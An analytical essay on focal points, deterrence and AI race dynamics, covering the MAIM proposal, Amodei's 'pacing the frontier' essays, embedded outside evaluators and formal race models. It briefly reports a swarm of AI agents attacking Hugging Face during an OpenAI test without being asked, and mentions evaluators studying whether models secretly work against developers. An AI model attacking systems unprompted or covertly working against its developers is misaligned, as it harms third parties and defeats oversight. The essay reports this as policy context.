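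### Meeting in New York

Schelling asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, to imagine they had to meet someone in New York City. The two couldn't communicate, and nobody had told either of them where to go. More than half chose Grand Central Station. When he asked what time they would go, nearly all said noon.

Trains from New Haven arrive at Grand Central, so each person could guess that the other would think of it, even though it is not an especially good place to meet. Schelling called this kind of outcome a focal point, one that people choose without arranging it because each expects the others to choose it.

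The economists Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden published a more careful experiment in 1994. They asked 88 people to answer some open questions in any way they liked. They asked another 90 the same questions, but told them to try to give the same answer as a partner they couldn't talk to.

| Question | Most common answer when choosing freely | Most common answer when trying to match |
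|---|---|---|
| **Any year** | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) |
| **Any number** | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |
| **Any boy's name** | John (9%) | John (50%) |

The chance that two people picked at random from the first group both wrote 1971 is under 1 per cent. For the second group, the chance that both wrote 1990 is about 37 per cent. When asked for a number, people who chose freely favoured 7, but people who wanted to match favoured 1, presumably because it comes first and they expected their partners to notice that too.

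Even so, the chance that two partners both wrote 1 was only 16 per cent. If someone had first announced "the answer is 1" to the whole room, nearly everyone could have matched, although they would have learned nothing about numbers. A strategist who publishes a proposal may be trying to help governments coordinate in the same way.

### The line between nuclear and conventional weapons

Schelling thought the line between nuclear and conventional weapons holds because everyone expects it to. The two kinds of weapon overlap in power. The smallest American nuclear warhead of the 1960s had the force of roughly 10 to 20 tons of TNT, and the largest conventional bomb the United States has dropped in war has the force of about 11 tons. Two enemies who wanted to limit a war could in theory allow small nuclear weapons and rule out large ones. But they would have to settle on a size, probably without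 talking, and neither could be confident that the other would stop at 5,000 tons rather than 8,000.

"No nuclear weapons" is a much easier limit to recognise than any partial limit. Schelling argued that once somebody had used even a tiny nuclear weapon, there would be no equally obvious place to stop. The first use could therefore do great harm by destroying the expectation that nobody would use nuclear weapons, even if it killed very few people.

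That expectation took time to form. In 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets just as you would use a bullet. In 1964 Johnson told voters that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon. When Schelling gave his Nobel lecture in 2005, no one had used a nuclear weapon in war for sixty years.

Schelling didn't create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, since the United States had already fought the Korean War without using nuclear weapons. Other explanations for why the line has held include governments' fear of retaliation and moral revulsion, to which the political scientist Nina Tannenwald gives much of the credit. But fear of retaliation doesn't explain why a 10-ton nuclear weapon should seem so different from an 11-ton conventional bomb. Revulsion explains it only if people already see nuclear weapons as a separate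 class, which is close to Schelling's point.

### What a text needs to create a focal point

An author who wants to create a focal point by publishing can't wait decades for a habit to form. We can work out what the text needs by asking when government A would follow a rule the text proposes.

A will follow the rule only if it expects B to. B can't follow a rule it has never heard of. If B has heard of it but thinks that A hasn't, B has no reason to expect A to follow it. If several proposals are equally prominent, A may follow one and B another. And if B would rather break the rule even when A keeps it, A should expect B to break it. So the parties must:

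1. know the text;
2. know that the others know it;
3. find it more salient than its rivals; and
4. each prefer to comply if the others do.

The second condition goes on indefinitely, because A also has to know that B knows that A knows, and so on. If a spy secretly gives each government a copy of the same proposal, both governments meet the first condition but not the second. A speech that both leaders attend establishes every level of this knowledge at once.

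The fourth condition rules out the prisoner's dilemma. A stag hunt meets it, but A still has to be confident enough that B will comply. Suppose A needs to be two-thirds confident, as in an earlier example, and knows that B prefers to comply if A does. A thinks there is a 0.9 chance that B knows the text, a 0.9 chance that B then thinks A knows it, and a 0.9 chance that B then finds it the most salient proposal. A therefore puts the chance that B complies at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, and complies too. If each chance is 0.85, the result is about 61 per cent and A does not comply, so a text can fail even when it probably meets every condition.

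None of these conditions requires the text to be true when its author writes it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang tried to apply deterrence to AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he went to lead AI at Meta. They call their regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to disable a rival's bid for AI dominance.

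The argument starts from the danger that one state's superintelligence would pose to other states. If the state loses control of it, everyone is at risk. If the state keeps control, it may be able to dominate its rivals. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, and they have the means, because large data centres are easy to find and very hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A government that expects sabotage has little to gain by starting the project.

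The authors hope this would postpone superintelligence without a long treaty negotiation. They don't want the standoff to last forever. In their best case, inspections and growing prosperity eventually allow the great powers to develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision.

Hendrycks and colleagues are inconsistent about whether mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) exists yet. In the abstract they claim that it "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers, but in the introduction they write that it "could emerge", and in their answers to common questions that it "may soon exist". These claims can be reconciled by separating vulnerability from deterrence. The data centres may already be vulnerable, but nobody is deterred until governments expect each other to exploit that. Hendrycks and colleagues write that "all that is necessary is that states collectively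 recognize their strategic situation". Publishing the paper could encourage that recognition, and if it does, the claim that MAIM is the default regime becomes true.

*Superintelligence Strategy* cites the ABM Treaty as a precedent. It argues that the superpowers deliberately protected their mutual vulnerability, and it calls for similar understandings that nobody will fortify data centres. The precedent is weaker than the paper suggests, since Nixon's government gave up nationwide missile defence largely because Congress wouldn't pay for it.

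### Objections to MAIM

MAIM needs a red line, but it is hard to say where to draw it. Hendrycks and colleagues think "artificial general intelligence" is too vague to guide policy and prefer to watch for specific abilities, above all fully autonomous AI research, which could lead to superintelligence very quickly. But a company can automate its research gradually. A rule against any automated research would be as clear as the rule against nuclear weapons, but leading companies would already be breaking it, while a rule against full automation would require someone to decide whether research that is 90 per cent automated counts.

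Rivals also have to see the line being crossed. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether it is running a chatbot or an AI that is designing its own successor. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes relying on espionage at first and on inspections later. It suggests that AI inspectors could examine a project and report only whether it complied, but calls this speculative. Even evaluators invited in by a developer have trouble. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model will behave elsewhere.

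A state that doubts it will get a clear warning has a reason to strike a rival's AI project early, especially if the project is getting harder to stop. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening them with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on what each level of escalation means, to put data centres far from cities, and to leave ordinary AI services alone.

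They also recommend security that would stop well-financed terrorists but not the most capable states. This follows from their theory, since a project that nobody can sabotage isn't deterred. But companies have their own reasons to want better security than that, and each one that tightens its security unintentionally makes MAIM a little weaker. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make them harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

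The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a further problem. Let G be what a government gains if its bid for dominance succeeds, L what it loses if a rival stops it, and *q* the chance of being stopped. The bid is worthwhile if

G × (1 − q) > L × q, or q < G / (G + L).

In the earlier example of a Soviet attack, L was so large that even a small chance of retaliation was enough to deter. But a government whose AI project fails loses mainly money and time. If G is 100 and L is 10, the bid is worthwhile unless the chance of being stopped is above 91 per cent. One possible reply is that a rival may also threaten things unrelated to AI. If this raises L to 1,000, a 9 per cent chance is enough to deter the bid. But the rival would then be threatening a much wider conflict, and the government may doubt that it would follow through.

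Hendrycks and colleagues write that states "will not sit by quietly" while a rival races towards a monopoly, but history gives some reason to doubt this. They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it never did so. Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks on anyone's data centres, and compare themselves to analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war.

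### Signs of adoption in Washington and Beijing

A government could adopt MAIM by secretly preparing to sabotage its rivals, but that wouldn't make MAIM a focal point, because rivals can't respond to a threat they don't know about. The relevant evidence is therefore what the two governments say to each other openly.

In the autumn of 2026 President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. Alberto Romero quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying "whoever wins AI wins". This is almost the opposite of MAIM, in which rivals sabotage a project because it is trying to win.

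The United States also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably welcome one, since they want rivals to avoid misunderstandings. But a hotline fails the specific-content test, because many people who have never heard of MAIM would also welcome one, and it involves no threat to disable anything.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains, they asked the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. They said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

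The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. John Schulman of the company Thinking Machines thought the statement's main value was building shared awareness that the companies need to coordinate. A public list of names helps with this because signatories can see who else has signed. But the statement didn't specify what they should do. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed it while admitting that he didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

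In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and during an OpenAI test a swarm of AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without anyone asking them to.

He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, like an employee's, to check whether it followed its own safety practices. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

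Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that giving evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow. His alternative, that companies could hold back new abilities from the public, would leave out most of what Amodei wanted.

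The essay easily passes the tests of access and timing for Altman's pledge. It also does well on specific content, since he accepted the form of access that Amodei had proposed. The counterfactual is less certain, because Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, and the company had already let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI might have expanded this work without the essay, though it probably would not have promised employee-like access on that day.

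### Were the pledges kept?

Anthropic began its in-house AI safety evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic thought pooled or government money should fund evaluators in the long run. On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" of the companies they assess, and for their pay not to depend on their findings.

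METR is a better test of the pledge. It says it takes no money from AI companies, though David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public.

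Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. So Anthropic has kept most of its promise, but with only one organisation. Reuters reported that in the negotiations beforehand, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. These are serious evaluators, but their assignments are short or narrow. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR's first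 assessment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the work but concluded it did not fulfil Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages and can talk to only some of its staff. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main job Amodei had in mind.

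OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the firings may make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

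In December, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company had delivered everything it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. That is right, but OpenAI has fallen much further short.

### Which text met the conditions better?

Amodei's essay did much better than *Superintelligence Strategy* on the first two conditions. Altman's public reply showed Amodei and everyone else that he had read it. For MAIM to do as well, Washington and Beijing would each have to acknowledge the threat of sabotage and see the other acknowledge it.

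The essay did less well on salience, because a competing standard soon appeared. On 29 September executives from six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but they didn't promise it the access an employee has. When OpenAI announced its four agreements in November, it said it was living up to the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. A company can now follow a weaker standard that has the president's support and still claim to be cooperating.

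On the fourth condition, admitting evaluators demands less of a company than slowing down does, and it may help the company's reputation. Anthropic had also promised to admit them even if nobody followed. This part of the plan therefore depended less on coordination than on other companies imitating Anthropic, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead also speeds up the field.

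The later steps, the ones that would slow AI down, do require others to comply. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that each company should simply not release a product it isn't confident in, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company is winning the race, and doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei may be sincere, but companies that are behind have less reason to accept a limit that could keep them there.

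China has even less reason to accept second place. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with it on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. In theory, MAIM has an advantage because it doesn't rely on a government accepting second place out of goodwill. The threat of sabotage is supposed to leave everyone with nothing to gain from racing.

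On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the first and most expensive stage of training its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones. These restrictions are real if Anthropic keeps to them, but outsiders have little way of knowing whether it does. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. The blogger does believe there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

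Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours later. They want flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. Companies would have to prove they can handle the risks of one level before moving to the next. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait roughly 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model can help improve its successors. Both proposals would slow AI down, but a company could comply with either while violating the other. OpenAI would measure a model's intelligence by how accurately it predicts text, and Pachocki has acknowledged that companies calculate this differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

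## What formal models of AI races say

Hendrycks, Amodei and Altman argued mostly in prose, while other researchers have modeled the same contest mathematically. Few people who hear about a race model will read its equations, so its effect depends largely on which results appear in its title, its abstract or other people's summaries.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that several later ones build on. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

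A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. These balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

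s = μ / (en),

or full precautions if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each takes half precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up, whose capability is lower by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win, so it holds back as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. With a gap of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader therefore takes only 20 per cent of full precautions.

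The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which is much more cooperative than their paper's title implies.

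### Is it safer not to know?

The paper's most surprising claim is that information is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that "we'd be better off not knowing". Taken at face value, this implies that companies should keep their test results private and that governments shouldn't publish estimates of a rival's progress. (It doesn't imply that anyone should suppress the model itself, which reveals nobody's capability.)

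The table supports a weaker claim. Complete ignorance is never the worst case, but when enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, teams that know everyone's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues mention this exception in the body of their paper but not in the abstract. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also omit it in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where they cite the model as showing that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

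The exception matters because complete ignorance is no longer possible. In 2013 one could reasonably say that nobody knew how hard AI was, but leading companies now publish their models' test scores, so the practical choice is between the table's last two columns.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, compared those two cases without the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, a lead of *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.5 wins 73 per cent of the time if *m* is 2, and 99 per cent of the time if *m* is 10. When information is public, rivals take more care over safety if they learn they are far apart and less if they learn they are close. On balance, the race is safer with public information than with private information, unless it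 is highly decisive.

In the 2013 model teams also choose only once, so a team that discovers a close rival can respond only by taking more risks. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. The paper was finished twelve days after Amodei's essay on pacing and opens with it. The firms' top speed is 1, safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. Transparency makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, because the longer a firm's progress stays hidden, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts.

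Suppose two evenly matched firms' profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both race, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Pacing together then lowers their profit growth by 10 percentage points a year, which is worthwhile if racing carries a risk equivalent to at least 10 per cent a year. But one firm may gain by racing alone. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find three ranges. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria. A widely believed forecast of racing could therefore do the most harm in this middle range.

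### When a moratorium pays

Roussel and colleagues ask when two self-interested states would stop racing to superintelligence. Each state either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. *W* is therefore the size of the winner's advantage. If the rival pauses, pausing is a state's best reply when

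C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1,

where *q* is the chance that the rival wins when both make the same choice, and σ measures how uncertain the technology is.

In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, with σ at 0.1, both race if *C* is below about 1.6. If *C* is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt. A smaller winner's advantage or more uncertainty lowers both thresholds.

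The outcome can differ when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states made the same choice. It pauses even against a racing rival once *C* is above about 1, since it will probably win anyway. But the rival races against a paused leader unless *C* is above about 3.7. So if *C* is 2, the leader pauses and the rival races.

A *C* above 1 is mostly a change of units from the 2013 model, although Roussel and colleagues present it as a departure. If *W* is 1 and *C* is 1.6, a state's payoffs are 1 for winning, 0 for losing safely and −1.6 for catastrophe. Adding 1.6 to each payoff and dividing by 2.6 gives 1, 0.62 and 0, without changing any of the state's choices. Those are the payoffs of a team in *Racing to the Precipice* with enmity of 0.38. "Catastrophe is much worse than defeat" and "the rivals don't hate each other very much" can therefore describe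 the same preferences, although only the first sounds alarming.

The word "moratorium" is also a little misleading. In the paper's appendix, when both states pause, one of them still wins a safe superintelligence. So the model shows when states would prefer slow and perfectly safe development. A ban that left neither state with superintelligence would have different payoffs.

The decision depends on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it will be safe. Their paper could help make its own conclusion true, because an official who read it and concluded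 that *C* was 3 rather than 1 would have a reason to pause if the rival did.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if the assumptions behind the case for racing are true, racing is extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. A rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy may attack first. An AI that can defeat a superpower's armed forces can also threaten the state that built it. And whoever controls that AI could overpower the rest of their own country, undermining the democracy the race was meant to defend.

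They conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, and illustrate it with these payoffs (A's come first here, though the paper's own table makes sense only if they come second):

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 10*p* from restraint and 1 + *p* from racing, so A should restrain if *p* is at least 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be "far from perfect" and still work.

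But the result depends on assigning 0 to being left behind. This makes a state left behind only slightly worse off than one in a race, which makes sense only if the race is nearly as bad as defeat. If being left behind were worth −71, A would need to be 90 per cent confident. Someone who fears Chinese domination more than a race could accept the whole argument about danger and still want to race.

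Katzke and Futerman give an example of this themselves. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead if the United States stops, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. They propose making China's restraint more certain, and they think it would be hard to hide the enormous data centres a rival project would need.

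### People playing the race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, all trying to build AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. In quite a few games the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. Good endings almost always required coordination, but in the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly, at least one party usually broke the agreement. In almost every game the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to wait, and no team ever chose to wait out of concern for safety.

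The rules encourage a lot of this. Each team has its own victory conditions, and military or cyber power can help it meet them. Teams commit to their moves simultaneously and can keep them secret. After a treaty, the facilitator may privately ask each party whether it will comply or try to defect, which prompts every party to consider defecting. The designers also set up the game so that companies get ahead of governments unless governments act early. The paper describes the game as "implicitly zero sum", even though all teams can lose together.

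The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote up what they remembered. Forms were filled in for only 17 of the 43 games, and the three acknowledge they may have steered the stories. At least 39 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and many of these players probably knew how an AI race was supposed to go. The games are therefore weak evidence about what real governments would do, but they do suggest that knowing about the danger isn't enough to stop people racing under rules like these.

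*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives better evidence about what makes players take risks. Players, in pairs, repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no difference.

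In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so, with the odds nearly doubling in the fullest statistical models. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, though the evidence for this was weaker. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment leaves out the shared disaster central to the other models. But if people react the same way outside the laboratory, news that a rival is taking safety risks may affect them more than news about the size of the danger.

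### One model, two summaries

A single model can support very different advice. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the equations from *Racing to the Precipice* to argue for windfall clauses, in which companies promise to share any enormous profits from AI. Here are two accurate summaries of the first case in the table, where neither of the two teams knows its own capability or the other's.

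> Two teams are racing to build the first AI. If one takes full precautions and the other takes half, the careful team wins only one time in eight. A team that expects its rival to take half precautions should do the same.

Two teams are racing to build the first AI. Without an agreement, each takes half precautions, and there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, and the race would be worth twice as much to both. If each team were half as bothered by the other's success, both would take full precautions even without an agreement.

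The first summary leaves out that both teams would gain by slowing down together, and the second leaves out how fragile that arrangement is. If one team takes full precautions, the other can raise its chance of winning from a half to two thirds by cutting its safety to about 82 per cent, and it benefits overall despite the extra risk of disaster.

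## How the idea of an AI race reached governments and developers

American officials now routinely describe AI as a race with China. In this framing, AI development is a contest with a finish line, and the loser suffers a lasting defeat. Officials could have taken the idea from formal models, strategic essays, lobbyists or watching what China does. The evidence is by far the weakest for formal models.

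### China's plan and the American chip controls

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, with milestones in 2020 and 2025. That November Eric Schmidt told a security summit that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* begins its timeline with this speech. Schmidt's dates match the plan's, so he seems to have turned Chinese ambitions into a forecast, much as American intelligence officers once forecast Soviet missiles from what an attack would require. His forecast for 2025 was wrong, or at least early. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

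Schmidt went on to chair the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2021. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* quotes the commission's warning that without action the United States would probably "lose its leadership position in AI to China in the next decade". The commission wanted a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to that equipment and to advanced chips.

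Some of the officials behind the controls had come from research institutes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the race narrative, names Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who had all worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology before they joined the White House. Matheny had also served on Schmidt's commission. The analysts therefore meet the tests of access and timing, and the controls on equipment match the commission's advice.

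They do less well on the counterfactual test. The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American chip technology and pressed the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, so some further controls were likely anyway. The analysts may have had more influence on how far the controls went, since the 2022 rules applied to a whole country rather than a few companies.

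It is also unclear how much concern about AGI influenced the rules. Officials defended them mainly on military grounds, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until a month later. According to Transformer, the fear that China would reach AGI first spread through the administration after that. By January 2025, Biden's senior aides were privately telling reporters that they had calculated every move to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch".

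### Two essays and another commission

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027 and superintelligence would soon follow. He thought superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that the Chinese Communist Party would race to build it once the Party understood this. He called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and, according to Transformer, manages more than $1.5 billion. He therefore profits if people believe his forecast, though he may also have chosen these investments because he believed it.

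Part of Aschenbrenner's argument comes from the Cold War. He thought any treaty to slow AI down would be extremely unstable, because a country that broke it could get far ahead. He compared such a treaty to complete nuclear disarmament and raised the objection Schelling had made in 1960, that cheating brings a greater advantage when arsenals are small. The most famous essay on the AI race therefore does use a strategic model from the RAND era, as a reason not to seek an agreement.

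Five months later the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, the first of its 32 recommendations according to MeriTalk. The timing and some of the content are consistent with Aschenbrenner's influence, since he had also expected a government project and compared it to the Manhattan Project. But people have compared ambitious research projects to the Manhattan Project for decades, so the phrase is weak evidence that the commissioners took it from him.

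One of them, Michael Kuiken, explained to Axios (2025) that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. If "everyone" includes the Chinese government, he was assuming the point that needed proof. The Obsolete Newsletter called the commission's evidence "threadbare".

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, appeared in April 2025. In it, American officials keep developing more capable AI because they think they will otherwise lose catastrophically to China. In one ending the race continues and superintelligent AI wipes out humanity, and in the other developers slow down and things go extremely well. As *Against racing to AGI* notes, Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted a race but did not endorse one.

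Vice President J. D. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. A player in a stag hunt has the same worry. Vance was probably already thinking this way, though. In February he had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by hand-wringing about safety. *AI 2027* passes the access test for Vance, but there is little sign that it made him more competitive. It didn't make him ready to slow down either, though its worse ending might have been expected to.

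Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is suspicious of both texts. He argues that defence contractors and AI companies benefit from stories about a rival winning, and that forecasts like *AI 2027* look much more precise than they are. He is right about the incentives, but they mostly explain why people repeat a claim and don't show that it is false, because contractors would also benefit from a real threat.

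### Lobbyists and the Action Plan

Companies were arguing that regulation would help China well before most officials had heard of AGI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. The AI Now Institute found that industry used the same argument against a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust bills and a bill on AI accountability. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

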